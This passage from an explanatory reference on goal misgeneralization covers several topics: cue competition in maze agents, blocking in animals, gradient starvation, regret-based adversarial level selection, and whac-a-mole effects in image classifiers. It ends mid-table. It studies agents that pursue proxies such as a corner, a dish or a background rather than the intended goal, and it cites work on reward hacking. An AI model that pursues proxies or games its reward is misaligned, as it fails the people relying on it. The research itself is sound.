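*w* + [(1/τ − *v*) / ‖*S*ᵀφ‖²] *S*ᵀφ

In this formula, φ is a list with a 1 for each feature the target has and a 0 for each one it lacks. *S* is a table of saliences, which determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. If all features are equally salient and do not affect one another, training divides the difference between 1/τ and the target's current value equally among the target's features.

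Suppose 1/τ is 2 and every feature starts at 0. An agent that trains on a red diamond needs 2 points of value, so red and diamond each gain 1. If it then trains on a red cross, red already supplies 1 of the 2 points needed. Red and cross each gain half of the missing point, so red rises to 1.5 and cross to 0.5. Diamond stays at 1 because the second target is not a diamond.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
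|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

This small example reproduces the main patterns in the agents' choices. Diamond keeps its value through the second stage, red grows stronger, and cross ends up with half the value it gets when the agent trains only on a red cross. The final values of diamond and cross also depend on which target came first. If the first target had been a blue diamond, red and cross would both have started the second stage at 0 and risen to 1, with no inhibition.

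Training can also be pictured geometrically, with the value of red on one axis and the value of cross on the other. Every combination that adds up to 2 lies on a straight line, and training moves the agent from its current point to the nearest point on that line, a move called a projection. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that training a linear model on one task after another works in the same way. If some set of weights solves every task, each projection moves the model closer to the smallest such set or leaves its distance unchanged.

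The fitted saliences also explain the difference between the red-cross and red-diamond agents. On the model's scale, the salience of a cross is 8.9, that of red is 4.5 and that of a diamond is 3.5. If learned values start at zero, the formula with the fitted values gives a red-cross agent a value of 0.97 for crosses and 0.47 for red. It gives a red-diamond agent 0.80 for red and 0.63 for diamonds. The red-cross agent should therefore follow shape and the red-diamond agent colour, as Brown and Young observed.

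### How well the model predicts the agents

Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions of itself. They measured error as the distance between the predicted and observed chances of reaching each object or neither. They also fitted each version only to agents with one target, then tested it on agents with two.

| Version | Error on all agents | Error on two-target agents after fitting to one-target agents |
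|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the targets | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Features do not affect one another | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Ignores the first target | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Every outcome equally likely | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Fitting a separate value for each feature to each agent's own choices took 2,980 numbers and gave an error of 0.125. The full model uses the same 57 settings for all 298 agents, yet its error is about nine-tenths of the way from the equal-chance baseline to 0.125. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 88% of clear cases. This fell to 79% when Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects, which is the better test of a model of preferences.

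The first target clearly matters, since ignoring it makes the predictions much worse. The evidence that order matters is weaker. The version of the model that ignores order predicts almost as well overall, and in cross-validation the gap between the two versions was smaller than the standard error of either. Brown and Young concluded that order effects are real but explain only a small part of the variation, and that their model may not capture them fully.

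The assumption that values add up is also only approximately right. When Brown and Young gave each agent a separate value for every object, the error fell from 0.125 to 0.092, so some agents must have valued particular combinations of colour and shape. For example, an agent might value red crosses more than the sum of its values for red and for crosses.

Brown and Young used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single seed. The yellow-line agents varied so much between seeds that one agent's preference, such as the red-diamond agent's for red, could be due to chance. The averages over many agents are more reliable.

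### Randomizing colour in the model

The following calculation is this reference's own, not Brown and Young's. It uses their model with equal saliences and a final value of 2, and adds a third feature to the target. Suppose the designer wants the agent to pursue a certain shape. In training, every target also has two proxies: a colour and a spurious marking, such as a stripe.

If the colour never changes, the three features share the 2 points equally and each is worth 2/3. Suppose instead that the designer changes the target's colour from red to blue to green, training the agent fully on each before moving to the next. After training on red, shape, marking and red are each worth 2/3. A blue target is then worth 4/3, because blue is still worth nothing. Training on blue makes up the missing 2/3 by adding 2/9 each to shape, marking and blue. Training on green adds another 2/27 each to shape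 and marking, which brings each of them to 26/27.

When red returns, the target's total value is too high, at about 2.6, because shape and marking have gained value during training on the other colours and red still has its original 2/3. Training therefore lowers all three. The values keep rising and falling by smaller amounts until shape and marking settle at 6/7 and each colour settles at 2/7.

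A shorter argument gives the same result. Every change to a colour's value comes with an equal change to the values of shape and marking, so shape and marking must each be worth the sum of the colours' values. With *K* colours each worth *c*, shape and marking are each worth *Kc*. A target must be worth 2 in total, so 2*Kc* + *c* = 2, which gives *c* = 2/(2*K* + 1).

| Colours in training | Shape | Marking | Each colour |
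|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 6/7 | 6/7 | 2/7 |
| 10 | 20/21 | 20/21 | 2/21 |
| Very many | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0 |

The model thus predicts proxy substitution, because the marking gains value only when colour stops predicting reward. It also predicts that the intended cue gains just as much, since the value that colour loses goes to every cue that still accompanies reward. Nothing in training directs that value to the intended cue alone.

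A common test would not detect this change. If the agent chooses between an unmarked object of the right shape and a marked object of the wrong shape, with colours that earned nothing in training, it will choose each half the time both before and after randomization, even though the marking's own value has risen. When the maze contains only a marked object of the wrong shape, the chance that the agent goes to it rises from 66% with one training colour to 73% with very many.

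With unequal saliences, randomization can make the agent's choices worse. Suppose the marking is three times as salient as the shape or the colour. With a fixed colour, the marking has a value of 1.2 and the shape 0.4. With very many colours, the values are 1.5 and 0.5. The ratio stays the same, but the gap grows from 0.8 to 1, so the agent chooses the marking over the shape 73% of the time instead of 69%. The marking's value rises most when the randomized cue was dominant. If the colour is eight times as salient as either the shape or the marking, the marking's value rises fivefold, from 0.2 to 1.

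The designer's choice of colours also matters. If the agent first trains only on red targets and the designer then switches to three other colours, red never appears again, so its value stays at 2/3 while shape and marking rise to 20/21. The agent would still be attracted to red objects of any shape, even though the new training colours were fully random. In error-correcting models, a cue loses value when it appears without the expected outcome. *Attention as Conditioning* (2025), which applies theories of animal learning to a simplified kind of language-model network, describes this for the corresponding update rule.

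A designer might lower the marking's value by adding distractors like Brown and Young's. If each maze also contained an object with the marking but the wrong shape, which earned nothing, every maze would be a distinguishing level. In the model, if the two objects have different colours and all values start at 0, the first training step raises the shape's value twice as much as the marking's. It also lowers the value of the distractor's shape.

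These results all depend on the model's assumption that cues share a single total. In Alavi's hand-worked classifier, by contrast, randomizing one proxy leaves the weights of the others unchanged. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents learned less about crosses from a red cross if they already valued red, which favours competition, at least in those mazes. The calculation also treats each colour as a separate feature, which may not hold if several training colours share a channel.

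The prediction would be easy to test in the same mazes. One group of agents would train on a marked shape in a single colour and the other on the same marked shape in many colours, with several seeds in each group. Each agent would then face a marked object of the wrong shape, in a colour that neither group had seen. If cues compete as they do in the model, the second group should go to that object more often.

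### Blocking in animals

Psychologists studied competition between cues long before anyone trained maze agents. In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a signal such as a tone comes before an outcome such as food. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed the best-known model of this learning in 1972. Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, gives the rule for two signals, A and B, that appear together before the outcome:

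Δ*V*ᴀ = *k*(λ − *V*ᴀʙ), where *V*ᴀʙ = *V*ᴀ + *V*ʙ

*V*ᴀ is the strength of the animal's association between A and the outcome, λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support, and *k* sets the speed of learning. B's strength changes by the same rule. The change in each signal's strength depends on the strength of both, because the animal learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened.

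Brown and Young's model has almost the same form as the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with 1/τ in place of λ and the agent's values in place of the associations. They took inspiration from the rule and noted the resemblance. Siegel and Allan (1996) point out in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* that the rule is also mathematically equivalent to a standard method for training simple neural networks without hidden layers.

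The rule explains an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin reported in the 1960s. Kamin taught rats that a sound predicted an electric shock, then added a visual signal to the sound and continued the shocks. The rats learned very little about the visual signal, while rats trained with the two together from the start learned much more about it. In the first group, the sound already predicted the shock, so the error was close to zero, too small for the rats to learn much about the visual signal. When Kamin strengthened the shock at the same time as he added the visual signal, the rats did learn about the signal.

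The red cross in the worked example shows partial blocking. After the first stage, red had reached only half of the final value because it had shared the credit with diamond, so cross could still gain 0.5. If red had reached 2 on its own, cross would have gained nothing.

Randomizing colour is closer to undoing another effect, overshadowing. An animal learns less about a signal when it always appears with a second signal than when it appears alone. In the calculation above, a fixed colour overshadows both shape and marking, and varying the colour removes most of that effect.

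*The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014) describes an experiment by Wagner and colleagues that comes closer to randomization. Rats were given a signal X, always together with either A or B. In one group, the outcome followed every AX pair and no BX pair, so A and B predicted whether it would occur. In the other group, the outcome followed half of the AX pairs and half of the BX pairs, so A and B carried no information. X preceded the outcome equally often in both groups, but the rats responded to it more when A and B were uninformative. Jones and Pearce found the same difference in their own experiment.

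The groups differed only in whether the other cues were informative, so this is the kind of matched comparison needed to show substitution. It doesn't exactly parallel the calculation, because X predicted the outcome only half the time, while the marking always accompanies reward. The simplest version of the rule also doesn't explain the result. If learning is equally fast whether or not the outcome occurs, the rule gives X a third of the maximum strength in both groups. Producing the difference requires another assumption, such as faster learning when the outcome occurs.

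The rule also predicted a surprising effect called overexpectation. In an experiment that Rescorla describes, Lattal and Nakajima taught rats that a light and each of two sounds predicted food. They then presented the light together with one of the sounds, followed by the usual food. The rats came to respond less to that sound, even though food had always followed it. The other sound kept its effect. Together, the light and the sound had predicted more food than arrived. The same thing happens in the colour calculation when red returns and the target is worth more than 2.

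Some experiments contradict the rule. Jones and Pearce compared two kinds of redundant signal in rats, with sugar solution as the outcome. X was a blocked signal, because it appeared only with A, which also predicted the sugar on its own. Y was followed by sugar when it appeared with B, but not when it appeared with C. The rule predicts almost no response to X and some response to Y, but the rats responded more to X. The difference was clear in the first test session and absent in the second, but significant across the two combined. Earlier studies had found the same difference in rats, pigeons and people.

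Jones and Pearce suggested that a redundant signal's influence depends on its own relationship with the outcome and on how much attention the animal pays to it. If maze agents learned in this way, the marking might already have substantial value while colour was fixed, and randomizing colour would mainly reveal that value. Rescorla also acknowledged evidence that two signals trained together do not always change equally in value, although the rule requires them to. However, these experiments provide little direct evidence about neural networks, because a network trained by gradient descent adjusts all its parameters to reduce the same error, whether or not animals learn from a shared error.

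### Gradient starvation

In neural networks, this shared error can leave too little signal for learning a second cue. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. The gradient determines how training changes each parameter. Once a network can classify an image confidently from one cue, that image contributes very little to the gradient, so the network learns little from it about any other cue.

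*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a small demonstration with two classes of points. In one version, no straight line could separate the classes, and the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position of each point. In the other, a slight shift opened a narrow gap between the classes, so the network could tell them apart by horizontal position alone, and it ignored vertical position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard methods for preventing overfitting did not change this.

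By the paper's definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when the training examples mix the two. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models, and assumes two classes and two features that overlap only slightly.

Applied in reverse, the theorem suggests that weakening the dominant cue should strengthen the network's response to the other cue, as in the colour calculation. This supports the prediction but doesn't prove it, because the theorem concerns a small change in a feature's strength, whereas randomization completely breaks the link between a cue and the correct answer.

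Starvation can also be less complete than blocking. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learning stops when the total strength reaches λ. The usual training error for classifiers keeps shrinking as the network becomes more confident but never reaches zero, so a second cue may continue to gain strength slowly. Brown and Young suggested that much longer training might make salience and earlier values less important. The training algorithm may matter too. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares optimizers when a network can learn either a rule or a misleading shortcut, and reports that some of the responses depend on the optimizer.

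*Gradient Starvation* also proposes a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs instead of large parameters. This stops the network from becoming extremely confident from one cue and leaves more of the gradient for the others. With this penalty, the network used both positions in the task with the narrow gap. If the method worked equally well in maze agents, they would learn more about both the shape and the marking while colour was still fixed, so randomizing colour afterwards would strengthen each cue less.

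## Cheese in the corner and cheese on a dish: letting an adversary choose the levels

If cues compete as they do in Brown and Young's model, randomizing a target's colour strengthens any marking that still accompanies reward. A designer who has noticed only the colour won't think to vary the marking. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require the designer to name the proxy. A program called the adversary searches for levels in which the current agent earns much less than it could, and the agent trains on those levels instead of a fixed mix. In theory, this works against every proxy that the available levels can separate from the intended goal. In experiments, it usually worked better than a fixed mix, but in one task a poor estimate of the agent's shortfall made it worse.

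### Regret

An agent's regret in a level is the gap between the best average reward that any policy could earn there and the average reward that the agent earns:

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, *V* is the expected reward (with later rewards discounted), and the maximum is over all policies π′.

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner, and cheese is worth 1. If the cheese is in the corner, the mouse earns 1 and has no regret. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it, the regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If walls completely enclose the cheese, the mouse earns nothing, but no mouse could earn more, so the regret is 0 − 0 = 0.

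Suppose 99% of the training levels have cheese in the corner and 1% have it elsewhere. On this fixed mix, the mouse already averages 0.99, and learning to find cheese elsewhere would add only 0.01. An adversary that maximizes regret would choose only the levels with cheese elsewhere, where the mouse earns nothing until it changes its behaviour. If the mouse then started to miss cheese in the corner, those levels would have the highest regret and the adversary would choose them again.

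An adversary that chose the levels with the lowest reward would not work, because it could choose mazes where no agent can reach the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the adversary's levels for most training mixes, compared with 18% of ordinary levels. The agents did badly even when the cheese was in the corner.

### Two theorems

Both of the paper's theorems allow training to stop within ε of the best possible score. The first covers the case described earlier, in which α ≤ ε. Distinguishing levels are then so rare in a fixed mix that an agent can follow the proxy and still score within ε of the best. The theorem also shows how much such an agent can lose if the share of distinguishing levels rises to β after training. Suppose that in each of these levels, some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses more than *C*. Then some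 policy within ε of the best in training will pursue the proxy perfectly afterwards and score more than β*C* below the best possible.

With α and ε both at 0.01, β at 0.9 and *C* at 0.8, a policy could score within 0.01 of the best in training and more than 0.72 below the best afterwards.

The second theorem concerns minimax regret, which means making the agent's highest regret as low as possible. If a policy π comes within ε of this minimum, then for every mix Λ of the allowed levels,

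*V*(π; Λ) ≥ max *V*(π′; Λ) − ε

When the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can take the best route in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. The regret of π is therefore at most ε in every level, and so is its average regret over any mix of levels.

This guarantee is strong because it assumes a lot. Coming within 0.01 of the best score in every level is much harder than coming within 0.01 of the best average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also proved the converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every mix is an approximate minimax-regret policy. The theorem therefore shows that minimax regret is the right objective, but not that a training method will achieve it. The guarantee weakens only gradually when the adversary is imperfect. If the adversary always finds a mix whose regret is within η of the highest, the agent's shortfall is at most ε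 + η.

The theorem also limits only how much reward the agent loses, so the agent can keep following a proxy if doing so loses little reward. These experiments used a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a mouse could make a ten-step detour to touch something yellow in every maze and lose less than 0.01 in discounted reward each time.

Regret also doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that this is a general problem with comparisons to the optimum. If the best possible outcome is worth 1, an agent with a regret of 0.4 achieves 0.6. The agent is an improvement if using no agent would have given 0.5, but it does damage if using no agent would have given 0.9.

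The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two doors, the mouse cannot tell which, and it can open only one. Whatever the mouse does, its regret will be at least 0.5 in one of the two versions of this level. Beukman, Coward and colleagues point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) that once the agent has reached this limit, the adversary chooses only levels where regret cannot fall further. If the mouse had a regret of 0.4 in another maze because it followed yellow, training would then not correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this problem in all three of their tasks by showing the agent the entire level.

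### Three tasks and a fixed mix

The tasks are simplified versions of games that Langosco and colleagues had used. Each takes place on a 13 × 13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The mouse has 128 steps. The network receives separate grids of yes-or-no values showing where the walls, the mouse and the other objects are, instead of a colour picture.

In the first task, the proxy is the top-left corner. In the second, it is a dish that usually lies under the cheese, and touching either object ends the episode. In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns reward only by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Collecting every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but when chests are scarce, a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time gathering more than it can use.

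| Task | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share of distinguishing levels that a fixed mix needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese on a random square | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same random square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

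Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained some agents only on ordinary levels and others only on distinguishing levels. They then tested every agent on both kinds of level. Almost all did well on ordinary levels. Agents that earned little on distinguishing levels usually still reached the corner or the dish, or carried many keys, so they had kept their skills and were pursuing the proxy.

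These results show that a fixed mix does produce such agents, which the first theorem showed only to be possible. For two of the tasks, the share needed was well above the 2% of random-coin levels that sharply reduced failures in CoinRun. However, the labels are approximate. Some "distinguishing" mazes have unreachable cheese, and sometimes all the surplus keys lie on the way to the chests, so collecting them requires no detour.

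Longer training should reduce ε and so let the agent learn from rarer levels. In the dish task, agents trained with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped following the dish after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, agents trained on a fixed mix for even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

### Two ways of finding high-regret levels

Both regret-based methods keep a store of 4,096 levels. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, alternates between two kinds of round. In the first, it draws new levels from the ordinary mix, runs the agent on them without training it, and stores those with the highest estimated regret. In the second, it trains the agent on stored levels, mostly those with high estimated regret, and updates their regret estimates.

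This method can repeat a rare level many times but can't create similar ones. The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels it has just used for training and stores the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could add or remove walls and move the mouse's starting square, but they could not move the cheese out of the corner or separate it from the dish. ACCEL could therefore vary a distinguishing level, but the first one had to come from the ordinary mix.

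Estimating regret requires knowing the best possible reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two approaches. The first calculated that reward exactly, with a program that found the shortest route to the cheese or, in the third task, compared 21,600 orders for collecting keys and chests. The second took the highest reward the agent had earned in that level and subtracted the agent's latest average reward. The second approach is more realistic, because few real tasks come with a program that solves them.

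In the corner task, every regret-based method produced agents that generalized correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, a tenth of what the fixed mix needed, and some needed even fewer. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three tasks at every share above zero. Based on the training settings, at a share of one in 100,000 the generator would have supplied only about 16 distinguishing levels during a full run of the corner task, so the agent must have learned mostly from repeated and edited copies.

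The make-up of the stored levels supports this explanation. In nearly every case, the adversary chose distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the ordinary mix. As these levels became rarer, the adversary found fewer of them. Each of the other methods had a share of distinguishing levels below which its agents followed the proxy. Some otherwise successful agents missed the cheese in a few parts of a maze.

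Like Langosco and colleagues, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried limiting how far the cheese moved, keeping it within a square region around the corner in the distinguishing levels. The fixed mix did badly at every region size. The regret-based methods found more of the distinguishing levels and in some cases produced agents that could find cheese anywhere.

### When the agent never finds the reward

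The exception was keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than the fixed mix when it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own record, because it did not select more of the distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that an agent is unlikely to earn a high reward by chance when there are only three chests. If the best possible reward is 2.9, but the mouse has never earned more than 1.3 and now averages 1.1, its true regret is 1.8 but its estimated regret is 0.2. ACCEL's level editing then made matters worse by filling the store with variations on the wrong levels.

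Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, found a similar problem in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both, and the few that require the key are the hardest. Estimating how much the agent could improve from its best run misses these mazes, because the agent must have had at least one good run for the estimate to show room for improvement. Level replay with this estimate did extremely poorly in mazes that required the key. Mead and colleagues got better results by looking for points in a run where the critic's estimate of the agent's prospects fell below its previous high.

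These experiments tested whether agents could open doors, not which goal they pursued. But the same weakness matters for proxies, because an agent that follows a proxy perfectly may never find the reward in a distinguishing level. Another way of choosing levels, which Mead and colleagues used for comparison, favours high "learnability", defined as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate. For a level with a reward of 1 and no discounting, the measures compare as follows:

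| How often the mouse reaches the cheese | True regret | Regret estimated from the best run | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| One run in ten | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both practical measures thus give the lowest possible score to the level that most clearly exposes the proxy. Mead and colleagues' own measure would also give it zero, because they exclude levels the agent has never solved to avoid impossible ones. These measures therefore depend on the agent sometimes reaching the intended goal by accident. This is likely in an open maze, where the mouse often passes the cheese on its way to the corner, but much less likely in a task that requires several correct steps in a row.

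In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) abandon regret, arguing that it often selects levels too hard for the agent to learn from. They instead score each level by how much one round of training on it changes the network's parameters. In unfamiliar mazes, their agents scored 0.964 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with 0.808 for the strongest earlier method. The minimax-regret theorem does not cover this approach, and the mazes did not separate a proxy from the intended goal. A distinguishing level might also score low if the mouse never finds the cheese and its critic has learned to expect no reward, because training on that level might then change the network very little.

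### The dish as the remaining cue

The dish task closely resembles what a designer faces after randomizing position. In ordinary levels, the generator puts the cheese and the dish together on one random open square, and the mouse also starts on a random square. Position doesn't predict reward, but the dish does, so a mouse that goes to dishes gets as much reward as one that goes to cheese. When levels that put the cheese and the dish in different places were too rare, the agents trained on a fixed mix went to the dish.

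This shows that an agent can follow a second object when position is random, but not that the dish replaced position, because position was random from the start. A matched comparison would need another group of agents trained with the cheese and the dish always in the corner. If those agents relied less on the dish than the agents with random positions, that would be proxy substitution.

The size of the effect also depends on the network's input, which gave the cheese's location in one grid but the dish's location in six identical grids. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the extra copies to produce a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. When they used only one grid for the dish, all the methods, including the fixed mix, were somewhat resistant to the proxy even when distinguishing levels were rare. The extra copies made the fixed mix much more likely to fail but had little effect on the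 regret-based methods.

In Brown and Young's terms, the copies probably made the dish more salient, so the 1% threshold holds for a dish with six grids and could be different for another object. The corner task needed ten times as many distinguishing levels, but the two tasks differ in more than the type of proxy, so comparing them cannot show that agents abandon an object more easily than a place.

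### Applying the theorems to proxy substitution

The share α depends on the proxy. If a designer scatters yellow cheese in 10% of the levels, α is about 10% for the corner but still zero for yellow. It would stay zero for yellow even if the designer scattered the cheese in every level. By the first theorem, an agent could therefore follow yellow without losing any reward in training, however long it trained.

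The second theorem has no such gap, because its guarantee does not depend on which proxy the agent follows. Suppose the allowed levels include some with a red wedge of cheese and a yellow ball. If the mouse switched from following the corner to following yellow, these levels would have high regret, and an ideal adversary would choose them next. Substitution could still happen during training, but an agent that ended up losing significant reward by following yellow would not be close to minimax regret.

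Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test this sequence, since each of their tasks had one main proxy. Combining the first two tasks would test it. Most levels would put the cheese and the dish together in the corner, a few would put them together elsewhere, and a few others would separate them. If the theory works in practice, whenever the agent starts to rely more on the dish, the adversary should then use the levels that separate the two more often.

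The adversary can choose only from the levels that the designer's software can produce. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese anywhere, separate it from the dish, or change whether keys or chests were scarce. ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the ordinary mix contained none. No one had to identify the corner as a proxy, but someone had to write an edit that could move the cheese out of the corner.

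If every piece of cheese in the software is yellow and nothing else is, following yellow causes no regret in any allowed level, so even a perfect adversary could not find a level that penalizes it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formalizes this limit. It calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if they have the same optimal policies under every available training distribution. A training method that could produce any optimal agent in such an environment could produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The agent could still learn the intended goal, but only if its inductive bias happened to favour that goal.

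### Correct reward in rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels, and they acknowledge that it may not be in practice. A designer is less likely to have checked the reward in such unusual situations. Suppose a programming error gives a reward of 1 for a yellow ball and 0 for a red wedge in one maze in 100,000. If the mix of mazes were fixed, the error would hardly matter. But a mouse that correctly went to the wedge would have a regret of 1 in that maze, so an adversary would choose that maze repeatedly and could teach the mouse to prefer the ball.

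Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the opposite assumption, that the reward is only an approximation. Their adversary chooses a reward function instead of a level. It looks for the worst one for the agent among those with a given correlation to the designer's reward, measured in the situations a trusted reference policy encounters. The agent trains to do as well as possible under that choice.

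This protects against some mistakes in the reward, but it also gives the agent a strong reason to avoid places the reference policy never goes, because nothing limits how bad the adversary can make the reward there. If the reference policy only ran to the corner, a mouse trained this way would probably avoid the rest of the maze, including any cheese there. The regret-based adversary would instead send the mouse to those places, which helps only if the reward there is right.

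## Image classifiers: measuring reliance on a second cue after the first is removed

None of the game studies randomized one proxy for one of two matched groups of agents and then measured how much each group relied on a second proxy. Li and colleagues came closer to this test with image classifiers in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Methods meant to reduce reliance on one proxy usually made their classifiers less accurate on images where another proxy was misleading. Some of this loss would occur even if the classifiers relied on the other proxy no more than before, and we can estimate how much of the loss that is from the published results.

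### UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset from composite pictures. A classifier has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture shows a car in front of a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with a smaller object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The car's body is the intended cue, and the background and the object are proxies.

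Each proxy matches the car type in 95% of the 8,000 training pictures, independently of the other. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the pictures, and neither matches in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, which is only 20 pictures. In the test pictures, all combinations are equally common. Standard training of a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, gave these results, averaged over six runs:

| Background | Object | Share of training pictures | Test accuracy |
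|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% | About 99% |
| Misleads | Matches the car | 4.75% | 82.3% |
| Matches the car | Misleads | 4.75% | 86.4% |
| Misleads | Misleads | 0.25% | 28.4% |

The average accuracy is 97.6% when each group is weighted by its share of the training data. The background gap is the accuracy on pictures where only the background is misleading minus this average, or 82.3 − 97.6 = −15.3 points. The object gap, calculated the same way for pictures where only the object is misleading, is −11.2 points. When both are misleading, the gap is −69.2 points, far larger than the other two combined, because neither cue then points to the correct class.

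Many studies report only worst-group accuracy. In UrbanCars, the worst group is nearly always one in which both proxies point to the wrong class, so this measure would not show that a remedy had narrowed one gap and widened the other.

### Remedies that use labels for one proxy

Li and colleagues tested four methods that require each training picture to be labeled with the background or object it contains. Group DRO concentrates on whichever group of pictures the network currently does worst on. Domain Independent training uses a separate output layer for each kind of background or object. SUBG discards pictures until all groups are the same size. DFR does the same, but retrains only the last layer of a network already trained in the standard way.

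The researchers gave each method labels for only one proxy, as if the designer had not noticed the other. (The results of standard training differ slightly between the two settings because the labels also determined when to stop training.)

| Method | Background gap, with background labels | Object gap, with background labels | Background gap, with object labels | Object gap, with object labels |
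|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −14.6 | −11.3 | −15.4 | −11.0 |
| Group DRO | −4.2 | −26.9 | −31.4 | −0.5 |
| Domain Independent | +2.2 | −27.0 | −36.1 | +2.8 |
| SUBG | +1.3 | −36.4 | −60.2 | +2.5 |
| DFR | −9.8 | −13.6 | −19.1 | −8.6 |

In all eight cases, the gap for the labelled proxy shrank and the gap for the other proxy grew. Most of the increases are too large to be chance. *Sebra* (2025), which reprints some of Li and colleagues' averages with their spreads, gives a spread of about five points for the object gap after standard training. DFR's increases of two to four points are therefore uncertain, but the other methods' increases are all at least 15 points.

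SUBG is the closest to randomization, because it breaks the link between the labelled proxy and the car type but leaves the other link in place. The comparison is not perfectly matched, because SUBG also cuts the training set from 8,000 pictures to 800. Only 200 pictures of each car type have a misleading background, and SUBG reduces the other groups to the same size.

With labels for both proxies, all four methods narrowed both gaps. Domain Independent training did best, with gaps of −2.2 and −1.0. SUBG's average accuracy fell to 71.1%, probably because making the groups equal in size now left only 80 pictures.

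### Allowing for lost support

The object gap can widen even when a classifier relies no more on the object than before, because the classifier may have lost the help that the background happened to give when the object was misleading.

One way to allow for this is to average the accuracy on pictures where the object misleads over two cases, one where the background helps and one where it also misleads. After standard training, the accuracies are 86.5% and 29.3%, for an average of 57.9%. After SUBG with background labels, they are 56.2% and 56.8%, for an average of 56.5%. The object gap more than tripled, yet a misleading object did about as much harm as before once the background's help and harm cancelled out. Li and colleagues did not report these averages, but they follow from the published gaps:

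| Method | Accuracy when the object misleads, with background labels | Accuracy when the background misleads, with object labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 57.9% | 55.5% |
| Group DRO | 54.3% | 52.6% |
| Domain Independent | 68.6% | 58.3% |
| SUBG | 56.5% | 31.8% |
| DFR | 61.2% | 55.4% |

By this measure, lost support could explain most of the wider gaps. The clear exception is SUBG with object labels, where accuracy fell by 24 points to well below the 50% expected from guessing. These networks must often have followed the background even when the car's body indicated the other answer, so this is the study's best candidate for proxy substitution. The smaller training set may have contributed, since a background is probably easier to learn from 800 pictures than a car's shape is.

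Alavi repeated the test in 2026 by editing every training picture, which kept the training set the same size. The task was to tell land birds from water birds, with the background and a watermark as proxies. On pictures where only the watermark was misleading, randomizing the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5%. On pictures where only the background was misleading, randomizing the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2%. In the worst group, where both were misleading, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the background was randomized and to 85.8% when the watermark was. These gains are much larger than the losses, so the results replicate the wider gaps but are not evidence that the networks relied more on the remaining proxy.

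Alavi also proved that, in a simple linear model, randomizing more proxies never lowers accuracy for the worst group, even when accuracy falls for other groups. Li and colleagues' results agree with this, since accuracy on pictures where both proxies were misleading rose in all eight cases above.

### Remedies without labels

Li and colleagues also tested methods that do not need labels for the proxies. Some change the training pictures in general ways, and others try to work out which pictures contain misleading proxies.

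| Method | What it does | Background gap | Object gap |
|---|---|---|---|
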